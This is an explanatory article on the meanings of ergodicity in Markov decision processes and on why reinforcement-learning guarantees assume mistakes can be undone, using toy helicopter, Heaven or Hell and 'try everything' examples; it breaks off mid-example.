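# Ergodicity as an assumption for safe learning in Markov decision processes, and why requiring it with probability one is too strict

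## Markov decision processes and the meanings of "ergodic"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent, such as a program controlling a robot, takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. At the start it does not know how its environment works, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of these actions will be mistakes. Most proofs that the agent will eventually act well assume that it can get back from wherever its actions take it, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is usually called ergodicity.

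The assumption is mild in a simulator that someone can restart at will, but it is often false for physical machines. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash, and proposes a weaker requirement to replace ergodicity. Which condition a crash violates depends on the meaning of "ergodic". Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and an environment can satisfy any one of them while failing another.

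### States, actions and a toy helicopter

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Unless noted otherwise, the sets of states and actions are finite and time runs in discrete steps.

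As a toy example, a helicopter can be on the ground, in the air, or crashed. On the ground, the agent can wait or take off. In the air, it can land or practise manoeuvres. Waiting, taking off and landing always succeed, but practising leaves the helicopter airborne with probability 1 − ε and crashes it with probability ε, for some small positive ε. The agent can never leave the crashed state, which makes that state absorbing. More generally, a trap is a state or set of states, such as the crashed state, from which the agent can no longer reach the rest of the environment, whatever it does.

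A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every time step. A deterministic policy picks a single action in each state, while a randomised one picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The helicopter could follow the plan "practise ten times, then land and stay down", but this is not a stationary policy on these three states, because the agent's choice in the air depends on how often it has already practised. With ε = 0.01, that plan ends in a crash a little under 10% of the time. An agent that practises for ever survives n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37% at n = 100 and goes to zero as n grows, however small ε is.

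Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with the probabilities

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

Several of the classes of MDP below are defined in terms of these chains. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there returns with probability one, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states fall into recurrent classes, which are sets of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves once it enters. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

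The toy helicopter has four deterministic stationary policies, since the agent has two choices on the ground, two in the air, and none that matter after a crash.

| On the ground | In the air | Recurrent classes | Transient states |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | land | {ground}, {crashed} | air |
| wait | practise | {ground}, {crashed} | air |
| take off | land | {ground, air}, {crashed} | none |
| take off | practise | {crashed} | ground, air |

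Only the last policy produces a single recurrent class, and it is the one that is certain to wreck the helicopter.

### Time averages and ensemble averages

The first sense of "ergodic" comes from statistical physics and probability theory, and it concerns two ways of taking an average. One is to follow a single run for ever and average the rewards along it, which gives the time average. The other is to start a very large number of runs and average the rewards they collect at one particular time step, which gives the ensemble average. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define a reward process as ergodic if, for every time step t,

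E[rₜ] = lim (1/T)(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) as T → ∞

almost surely, that is, with probability exactly one. This is hard to satisfy, because the process has to be in its long-run condition from the very first step. They therefore add a weaker notion, asymptotic ergodicity, under which the time average need only equal the limit of E[rₜ] at late times.

The time average and the ensemble average can differ. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and stays there. It receives a reward of 1 per step in one room and 0 in the other. Every run then has a time average of either 0 or 1, but the ensemble average is ½ at every step.

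Baumann and colleagues open with a less artificial case. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route goes through a crowd and takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% risk that somebody in the crowd destroys the robot, which permanently ends its deliveries. The safe route avoids the crowd and takes 20 steps. A completed direct trip is worth 90 points, so the expected value of the first one is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. The safe route yields a certain 80, so the direct route is better for a single trip.

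Now let the robot take the same route every time. On the direct route it completes its k-th trip only if it has survived all k passages through the crowd, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. Counting a trip that ends in destruction as worth nothing, the expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8910(1 − 0.99ⁿ),

and the safe route's total is 80n. The direct route is ahead at first. From the twelfth trip on, though, its expected earnings per trip are below 80, because by then a noticeable share of robots are out of service, and the lead starts to shrink. After 22 trips the totals are 1767.5 and 1760. After 23 they are 1838.9 and 1840, and the safe route stays ahead from there. By trip 100 it leads by 8000 to about 5649. The direct route's expected total never reaches 8910 however long the run, since the robot completes 99 trips on average before its destruction.

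The figure of 23 depends on counting by trips. If the robot sets off again as soon as it finishes, it can make two direct trips in the time of one safe trip, and by the same arithmetic the crossover comes later, at around 1,900 time steps, or 95 safe trips. It still comes because the direct route's total has a ceiling, while the safe route's total grows without limit.

In this example, the expected value of an early trip is misleading, but the expected total over a long run favours the safe route, as the time average does. The reward process on the direct route is ergodic in the weaker, asymptotic sense. Its time average is zero because every robot is destroyed sooner or later, and its ensemble average, 90 × 0.99ᵏ at trip k, also goes to zero. It fails the strict definition because the first trip has an expected value of 89.1 and the long-run average is 0. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing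 states such as the robot's destruction among the things that break ergodicity, but they also prove that a chain with a single recurrent class and no fixed period of return gives an asymptotically ergodic reward process. The direct route satisfies both conditions, with "destroyed" as its single recurrent class.

Their second example better shows how expected values can mislead. A player starts with 100 and stakes a fraction α of current wealth on each toss of a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth after T rounds is 100(1 + 0.05α)ᵀ, so maximising it means staking everything each time. But one head and one tail then multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical run loses about 5% a round. In simulation, all ten randomly chosen players who staked everything ended with close to nothing. The expectation stays high only because of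 a few very lucky runs. Yet a long enough streak of heads can make up any loss in this game.

Agreement between time and ensemble averages is therefore a poor guide to whether mistakes are reversible. In the coin game, the two averages differ even though there is no trap. On the direct route, they agree in the limit because every run eventually ends up in the trap.

### Ergodic under every policy

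Baumann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning papers typically use "ergodic" to describe the MDP, not the stream of rewards. Under the textbook definition, which they take from Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes*, an MDP is ergodic if every deterministic stationary policy produces a chain that consists of one recurrent class. This means that under any such policy, no state is transient and no two groups of states are closed off from each other. Dewanto and Gallagher call this a "recurrent MDP".

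Some authors also require an ergodic chain to be aperiodic, which means that the numbers of steps in which it can return to a state have no common divisor greater than one. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) includes this in its definition. The third policy in the table above, take off and land for ever, is periodic because the helicopter is back on the ground only at every second step. Pesquerel and Maillard (2022), in *IMED-RL*, do not require aperiodicity, and admit in a footnote that "irreducible" would be more accurate and that "ergodic" is a standard abuse of terminology in the field.

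With or without that addition, the condition is very strong, because an agent in such an MDP cannot avoid any state forever and so needs no strategy to explore. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an agent that has to visit each state a prescribed number of times, and shows that under the textbook assumption any stationary policy eventually does so.

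Hardly any environment in which the agent has real control is like that. In a maze of connected open cells, for example, the agent can step to a neighbouring cell and back again, or stand still. No mistake is final, since the agent can walk from any cell to any other. But under the policy of standing still everywhere, each cell is a recurrent class of its own, so the maze is not ergodic in the textbook sense.

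A slightly weaker condition is that the MDP be unichain, meaning that every deterministic stationary policy gives a chain with exactly one recurrent class, plus possibly some transient states that the agent passes through and eventually leaves for good. The maze fails this condition too, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, explain why such failures are so common. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the MDP can be drawn as a graph with an arrow for each possible move, and it is unichain exactly when any two cycles in the graph share a state. If the agent can stand still in two different cells, the graph has two cycles that share no state. Forbidding the agent to stand still does not help much, because moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells is also a cycle, and all but the smallest mazes have room for two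 separate pairs of such cells.

The property is also easily lost. Arora and colleagues point out that joining two unichain MDPs by a passage in each direction generally gives an MDP that is not unichain, even though the agent can move freely between the two halves. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives an example of an MDP that stops being unichain when one action is added that leaves the agent in place. The property is also hard to check. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The paper gives fast methods for special cases, such as an MDP with a state that is absorbing under some action.

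An MDP that is not unichain is multichain, meaning that at least one policy gives a chain with two or more recurrent classes. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that many authors also use "multichain" loosely, for any MDP. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* does this by requiring only "one or more" recurrent classes under some policy, which every finite MDP has. Both the maze and the toy helicopter are multichain in the strict sense, so the term does not distinguish an environment in which the agent can undo everything from one in which a single manoeuvre may end the experiment.

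### Ergodic under some policy

The two differ in their quantifier, which changes from "every policy" to "some policy". An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states s and s′, some stationary policy takes the agent from s to s′ with positive probability. The maze is communicating, but the toy helicopter is not, because no policy leads from the crashed state to any other state.

Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" in essentially this sense. They call an MDP ergodic if any state is reachable from any other by following a suitable policy, or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their formal condition applies to a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs that the agent might be in. For a single known MDP, it requires that for all states s and s′, some policy starting in s reaches s′ with probability one.

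For finite MDPs, requiring that the agent can reach every state with probability one is equivalent to requiring positive probability, as the definition of a communicating MDP does. Suppose an MDP with N states is communicating, and let the agent choose uniformly at random among its actions at every step. From each state, some chain of at most N − 1 moves, each with positive probability, ends in the target state s′. The random agent therefore has a positive probability of reaching s′ within N − 1 steps from any starting state. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities. If the agent fails, its chance of success within the next N − 1 steps is again at least q. The chance of failing m times in a row is at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows, so the agent reaches s′ with probability one. This argument requires that the agent can always try again after a failed attempt, which is impossible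 after the crash in the toy helicopter example.

Moldovan and Abbeel were not the first to use the word in this way. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* defines an MDP as ergodic if there is a policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability one. It notes that this is the least demanding definition, since other authors require ergodicity under every policy. The finite MDPs that satisfy this weaker definition are again exactly the communicating ones, because the random agent of the last paragraph keeps returning to every state. From here on, an unqualified "ergodic MDP" has this meaning. To check whether an MDP is ergodic, one can draw an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action can lead from s to s′, and then use a standard graph search to test quickly whether the arrows lead from every state to every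 other.

A slightly wider class matters for the theory of learning. An MDP is weakly communicating if its states divide into a closed set, within which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and a possibly empty set of states that are transient under every policy. Suppose a helicopter that cannot crash starts in a crate, and every action in the crate leads to the ground. The agent leaves the crate once and never returns, so this MDP is weakly communicating but not communicating. If the agent could also choose to stay in the crate for ever, the crate would be recurrent under that choice, and the MDP would not even be weakly communicating.

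Arora and colleagues state that every textbook-ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and that every unichain or communicating MDP is weakly communicating, but that none of these implications holds in reverse. The table compares the maze and the toy helicopter with a third case, a doomed helicopter that can only take off or practise.

| Class | Requirement | Maze | Toy helicopter | Doomed helicopter |
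|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook ergodic | one recurrent class and no transient states, under every policy | no | no | no |
| Unichain | one recurrent class under every policy, transient states allowed | no | no | yes |
| Multichain (strict) | two or more recurrent classes under some policy | yes | yes | no |
| Communicating | any state reachable from any other under some policy | yes | no | no |
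| Weakly communicating | as above, apart from states transient under every policy | yes | no | yes |

The doomed helicopter in the last column always crashes, yet it counts as unichain and weakly communicating because its closed set is the crashed state and every state before the crash is transient. These two conditions exclude only disasters that the agent could have avoided, because they make the long-run outcome independent of the agent's early choices. Restoring the options of waiting and landing removes the helicopter from both classes, since the agent's early choices can then affect whether it crashes.

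A designer's choice of state set can also put an MDP outside the communicating class without endangering the agent. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, mention the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A wall with a hole in its middle is a valid configuration, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall. In the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, designers usually allow every combination of position and speed, including a car at the left edge of the track that is already moving right. The car can't get into that state, because it can only arrive at the left edge by driving left. Such states create a problem for learning algorithms that rely on the diameter, a measure of how long the slowest trip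 between two states takes, because they make it infinite. But the agent never enters these states, whereas it can enter the crashed state and be unable to leave.

The same difference appears when we apply to the helicopter a standard method for turning a communicating MDP into a textbook-ergodic one. Pesquerel and Maillard observe that in any communicating MDP, a policy that gives every action at least some fixed positive probability visits every state infinitely often. This randomness can be built into the environment, which then responds, once in a thousand steps on average, as if the agent had picked an action at random. Pesquerel and Maillard built it in this way to produce ergodic versions of standard test problems. In the maze, an agent that intends to stand still then eventually visits every cell, so the textbook condition holds. In the toy helicopter, an agent that intends to wait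 on the ground occasionally takes off by accident, sometimes practises by accident, and eventually crashes. Every policy then has the single recurrent class {crashed}, so the MDP is unichain even though a crash is certain.

These differences in meaning affect how to read current work. In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) call ergodicity a restrictive assumption and say that most existing analyses of their problem rely on it and on access to a simulator that the learner can query. They prove the first guarantees of their kind for weakly communicating MDPs. These guarantees cover the maze, which the textbook condition excludes, but not the toy helicopter, which is not weakly communicating either.

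## Why learning guarantees assume that every mistake can be undone

The guarantees of Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, like almost all others of their kind, do not cover the toy helicopter, because a proof of efficient learning has to limit how much the agent loses through its trials. After a bad trial, an agent that can always get back to where it was loses only the time it takes to return, but if it cannot get back, the loss grows for as long as the run lasts. The proofs therefore depend heavily on ergodicity, though Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present it as "a harmless technical assumption".

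### Optimism and R-MAX

Many exploration algorithms follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means that the agent assumes the best about any action whose outcome it does not know. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed one of the simplest, R-MAX, for games against an opponent. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one possible move.

The agent keeps a model of its environment and adds a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward Rmax at every step forever. At first the agent marks every action in every state as unknown, and in the model each unknown action leads to the fictitious state. The agent then uses this model to find the best plan for the next H steps and carries it out, recording where each action takes it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that pair as known, replaces the imagined transition with the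 observed frequencies, and plans again.

The agent seeks out unknown actions because its model assigns them the highest reward, so it needs no separate rule for exploration. If a plan never leads to an unknown action, it uses only the parts of the model that match the real environment (up to small estimation errors), and the agent collects the reward it planned for. That reward is at least as high as the best achievable one, because the model errs only by overstating rewards. Any shortfall must therefore come from runs in which the agent tries an unknown action. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that, for any tolerance α, either the agent's average reward over the H steps is within α of the optimum, or it tries an unknown action during those steps with probability at least α/Rmax.

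Exploration ends because there are finitely many state-action pairs and each needs finitely many trials. It takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the environment and the accuracy required. The agent may collect little reward while exploring, so Brafman and Tennenholtz let it run long enough afterwards to make up the loss.

A helicopter that crashes cannot recover the reward it loses. The proof counts an action as known only after more than (4NHRmax/α)³ trials, where N is the number of states. With the toy helicopter's three states, plans of 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 1,200³, or about 1.7 billion trials. A programmer would choose a far smaller threshold, but even 500 practice steps are too many if each carries a 1% risk of a crash, because the helicopter has only about a 0.7% chance of surviving them all. The agent learns from its first crash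 that practising is dangerous, but can no longer use that knowledge. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, classical exploration methods of this kind explored less well than a version with a safety constraint.

The R-MAX theorem still holds in this case, but only because Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its average reward from the worst starting state. For the toy helicopter, that is the crashed state. If the reward there is always zero, every policy has a value of zero, and an agent that has just crashed has achieved the optimum. In discussing this definition, Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a learner whose first action is wrong and takes it to a state of very low value. They argue that it could not have guessed the right action without prior knowledge, and that one can expect it to learn good behaviour only in states it can visit many times. They conclude that their results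 are "primarily interesting" where every state is reachable from every other under every policy, which is the textbook sense of ergodicity.

### Regret and the diameter

Another way to judge a learner is to count everything it loses while it learns. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two quantities that most later work has adopted. The first is regret, the reward that the agent loses over a run compared with a reference policy that started from the same state. If ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve from there, the regret after T steps is

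Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

An agent learns successfully in this sense if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss stays above zero however long the agent learns.

The second quantity is the diameter, the average length of the slowest trip between two states under the best policy for each trip:

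D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[number of steps from s to s′ under π].

A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating.

Jaksch and colleagues analyse an algorithm called UCRL2, which is also optimistic. It keeps the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given its observations so far, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it. When it has doubled its number of visits to some pair of state and action, it updates the set and chooses again. For an MDP with S states, A actions, and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − f,

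Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/f)).

The right-hand side grows like the square root of T, apart from the logarithm, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero if D is finite.

Adding a repair crew to the toy helicopter example changes the bound. At each step after a crash, the crew has a fixed probability of repairing the helicopter and putting it back on the ground. No agent can lose more than T in T steps, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. The table shows when this happens for a crash risk of 1% per practice step and f = 0.05.

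| Average repair time | Diameter | Steps until the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 101 | about 5.4 billion |
| 1,000 steps | 1,001 | about 630 billion |
| no repair | infinite | never |

The absolute numbers are very pessimistic, since the constants in the proof are loose and UCRL2 may do much better in practice. The trend is real, however. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is an MDP with a given S, A and D on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10, D is not too small and T is at least DSA. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of T/100, this lower bound equals 0.015T. So for any algorithm and any long run, there is a communicating MDP in which the agent loses a fixed share of the reward over the whole run, because recovery is always possible but takes too long.

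Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds of this type, because an exploring learner may end up in a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to get out. Later work has replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the span of the optimal bias, which is the largest difference the starting state can make to an optimal agent's total reward. The span stays finite in weakly communicating MDPs, where the diameter may be infinite. It doesn't help in the case of the unrepaired helicopter, because an agent on the ground can keep earning reward forever and a crashed one can't, so the difference between the two starting states grows without limit.

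Research on this problem has concentrated on the speed of learning. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) compare algorithms by their burn-in cost, the number of steps before regret starts to grow at the best possible rate. For the only earlier algorithm that was both practical to compute and optimal in the long run, the burn-in grows with the 40th power of the number of states and the 20th power of the number of actions. With three states, two actions and a span of 1, it exceeds 10²⁵ steps, compared with 54 for their own algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithms. But they also assume that the MDP is weakly communicating, and explain that without resets, sublinear regret requires some structural assumption of this kind.

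### Heaven or Hell

A simple example shows why learning guarantees assume that every mistake can be undone. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes an MDP with three states. The agent starts in the first state and has two actions, each leading to a different one of the other two states, both of which are absorbing. In "heaven" the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and in "hell" it receives no reward. The agent knows all of this except which action leads where. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

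Consider two possible environments. In one, action a₁ leads to heaven and the other action leads to hell, and in the second the outcomes are swapped. Let q be the probability that the agent's first action is a₁. It is the same in both environments because the agent has no evidence yet about which one it is in. If a₁ leads to heaven, the agent goes to hell with probability 1 − q and loses a reward of 1 at each step, so its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)T. If a₁ leads to hell, its expected regret is qT. The two add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one environment. This holds for every learning algorithm, including those that choose at random, and no amount of computing power or data from later steps changes it.

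*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent starts in a good state. One action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in that state, and the other sends it to a trap where it gets no reward. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent does best by staying where it is, but it does not know which action does that, so the same argument applies.

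Caution does not help either. Suppose the two environments are equally likely, and Osband and Van Roy's agent has a third action that it knows to be harmless, which pays ½ and leaves it in its starting state. If the agent waits for ever, it loses ½ per step compared with heaven, whichever environment it is in. If it stops waiting and picks another action, it has an even chance of earning 1 or 0 on every step from then on, so it still loses ½ per step on average. Its expected regret over T steps is therefore T/2 whatever it does. As Plaut and colleagues describe the dilemma, the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it because it might lead to disaster.

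Now suppose that hell has an exit that leads back to the start and takes D steps on average to reach. The agent can try one action, and if it lands in hell, it can leave and take the other. It loses about D steps of reward, however long the run is. In the proofs, ergodicity thus turns a loss proportional to T into a fixed one.

The example also shows that prior knowledge of the environment could replace the assumption. Kosoy argues that an agent cannot avoid traps without some such knowledge, but that this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Kosoy does this by letting the agent ask an adviser, as do Plaut and colleagues.

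### States that the agent cannot reach

The impossibility result concerns traps that the agent can enter. A diameter can also be infinite because the agent can never reach some states, like the wall with a hole in Breakout. In that case, the assumption can be weakened, with some drawbacks.

Such states are harmless in themselves, but they mislead an optimistic agent. Fruit and colleagues explain that UCRL2 assigns a state it has never seen the maximum reward and the highest probability of being reached that the data allow. If the state is unreachable, the agent keeps trying to reach it, and its regret grows linearly. This happened in their experiment with the taxi problem, a standard test in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The usual description has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them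 never occur. UCRL2's regret grew linearly when these states were included and levelled off once Fruit and colleagues removed them.

Their own algorithm, TUCRL, learned in both cases. It divides the states into visited and unvisited ones. For each action in a visited state, it treats a move to an unvisited state as possible only while the agent has tried that action no more than about √(t/SA) times by step t. After that, it treats such a move as impossible. Because the threshold rises with t, TUCRL treats the move as possible again from time to time, at longer and longer intervals. Ignoring logarithms, its regret grows like the square root of T, with the diameter of the reachable part in place of the full diameter.

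TUCRL can explore efficiently without prior knowledge when some states are unreachable, but not when there are traps, although Fruit and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to do so in "any finite Markov Decision Process". For an MDP with several separate regions, they assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The toy helicopter breaks this assumption, since the agent can go from the ground to the crashed state but not back. Fruit and colleagues call the assumption fairly common in practice because it holds wherever something resets the environment, and they give mountain car, Atari video games and the taxi problem as examples.

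Not knowing whether a state is reachable can increase regret even when the state is harmless. In communicating MDPs, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only like log T, which is better than its square-root bound. Fruit and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can match this when some states may be unreachable. Their example has two states, x and y, and the agent starts in x. There it can take a safe action that gives a reward of ½ per step, or an action b that gives no reward but moves it to y with probability p. In y it can get a reward of 1 per step forever. The best policy is to keep taking b until the agent reaches y if p is positive, however small, and never to take b if p is zero.

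Each try of b adds ½ to the agent's regret if p is zero, so for regret to grow only like log T, the agent must limit itself to roughly log T tries. But if p is positive, it needs about 1/p tries to reach y. Suppose the agent makes 2 ln T tries, which would give a regret of ln T when p is zero. If p = 0.01, it needs about 100 tries, so ln T must be about 50 and T about 5 × 10²¹. Until then, it will most likely lose half the available reward. So an agent can have logarithmic regret when y is unreachable only if it accepts linear regret for an exponentially long time when y is merely hard to reach. Fruit and colleagues recommend giving up the logarithmic rate, and TUCRL does so.

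*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) has since settled how fast regret must grow in the long run if the MDP is communicating. Earlier work had shown that any algorithm that learns reasonably well on all such MDPs has an expected regret of at least K(M) · log T, up to terms that grow more slowly. The constant K(M) depends on the MDP and measures how much reward the agent must give up to rule out every alternative that would call for a different policy. Boone constructs an algorithm that attains this rate with the same constant. Previous exact results of this kind required the MDP to be ergodic in the textbook sense, under every policy, so the new one covers many more environments, including the maze. But it explicitly assumes a finite diameter, and the Heaven or Hell problem shows that no version of it can cover avoidable traps without some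 other source of help.

### Resets, and regret from where the agent now stands

Two other common approaches avoid any assumption about which states are connected, but they assume recovery in a different form.

The first way to make mistakes recoverable is to let the agent learn in episodes, returning it to a starting state after every H steps. A crash then loses the agent at most the reward from the rest of the episode. In the Heaven or Hell problem with resets, an agent that goes to hell in the first episode knows what to do in the second, and its total regret is at most H however many episodes follow. Regret bounds for episodic learning therefore don't require ergodicity. They do require resets, which are easy in a simulator, but in a physical system somebody has to carry them out.

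The second approach changes what the agent is compared with. Regret as defined above compares it with a policy that started from the same state and may by now be somewhere much better. One can instead ask at each step how well an optimal policy would do from the agent's present state. Zamir and colleagues study a measure of this type called γ-regret,

Σₜ ((1 − γ)V*(sₜ) − rₜ),

where V*(sₜ) is the highest expected sum of future rewards from the state that the agent is now in, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1. Algorithms exist whose γ-regret is sublinear in every finite MDP, with no condition on its structure.

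They achieve this because the measure stops counting a crash after the step on which it happens. Suppose that the agent picks the wrong action in the Heaven or Hell problem. Its γ-regret at that step is at most 1. It is then in hell, where even the best policy earns nothing, so it adds no further γ-regret. Over a million steps, its γ-regret is at most 1, while its ordinary regret is about a million. As Plaut and colleagues put it, an agent that enters hell counts as successful by this standard. Jaksch and colleagues had already noted that the two measures can differ greatly. With γ = 0, any agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has no γ-regret along its own path, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

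Zamir and colleagues show that in a weakly communicating MDP, a bound on γ-regret also gives an optimal bound on ordinary regret, given a suitable choice of γ close to 1. Long-run prospects in such an MDP are equally good from every state, so it matters little whether regret is measured from the agent's present state or its first. In an MDP with traps, this choice determines whether a crash counts as a failure. Kosoy considers both episodic learning and regret measured from the present state unacceptable for tasks such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters.

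### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a large class of agents judged only by how well they do from their present position tend to get into trouble.

Their setting is much wider than finite MDPs. An environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including one where what happens next depends on the entire history. The value of a policy at a given time is the discounted sum of its expected future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the difference between the best achievable value and its own value goes to zero with probability one. Both values are calculated from the agent's current history onward, so an agent in a trap from which nothing can be gained is optimal.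 Cohen and colleagues stress that this is much weaker than sublinear regret, which requires the agent to do as well as was possible from the beginning.

The theorem needs one condition on the true environment, called the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability one, either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. An event is accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable situation from which some fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least p, for some fixed p above zero.

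The proof rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma: if a situation recurs for ever, the agent will carry out every computable plan of finite length from that situation infinitely often. Suppose that an agent is airborne infinitely often but practises manoeuvres only five times. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth practice, then gives the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in it. Since the agent never practises a sixth time, it experiences the same things in both environments. But in the second, whenever it is airborne, it is one action away from a value of 1, while by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1 by some margin. The difference never goes to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. An induction extends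 the argument to plans of several steps.

If an event remains accessible, the agent makes infinitely many attempts at the plan that leads to it. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, so the chance that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This bound goes to zero as n grows, which proves the theorem.

The event could be the agent's destruction. In the toy helicopter, taking off and practising leads to a crash within two steps with probability 0.01, and this plan is available as long as the helicopter is intact. If no policy earns close to the maximum reward for ever, an asymptotically optimal agent therefore crashes with probability one. It may practise less and less often as it learns, but it never stops for good. In other environments, the agent might instead lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation,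 reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself. They concede that the word does not fit every case, since nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for being unable to destroy itself.

Weakening the requirement further changes little. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to approach optimal performance on average over time. For such an agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible from the agent's situation at a positive share of all time steps. The three best-known designs with guarantees of this kind all try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. One is a version of Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its belief and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

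The argument's main weakness when applied to real machines is the wide range of environments the agent must allow for. An engineer can be confident that a sixth practice flight will not bring unlimited reward, and an agent with that knowledge built in has no reason to test it. Cohen and colleagues chose the wide range because an advanced agent in the real world will not face a small, fully observable MDP. Their result leaves open what an agent designed to meet a weaker standard can achieve, and they propose one that leaves exploration to a mentor. But the result does show that an agent that can be destroyed should not be required to guarantee eventual optimality in every computable environment. They also point out that an algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different distribution, whereas one that assumes an ergodic environment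 may fail catastrophically in a real one.

People do not meet the standard either. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them, as a boy, thought he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He considered it unlikely and did not try, but it troubled him that he might be missing a great opportunity and would never find out.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

A Bayesian agent can make the same decision as the child. It starts with a belief about which environment it is in, updates this belief as it observes more, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value under that belief. It explores only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the loss from exploring, so at some point it may decide to stop. Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it.

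Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward above 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting time i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

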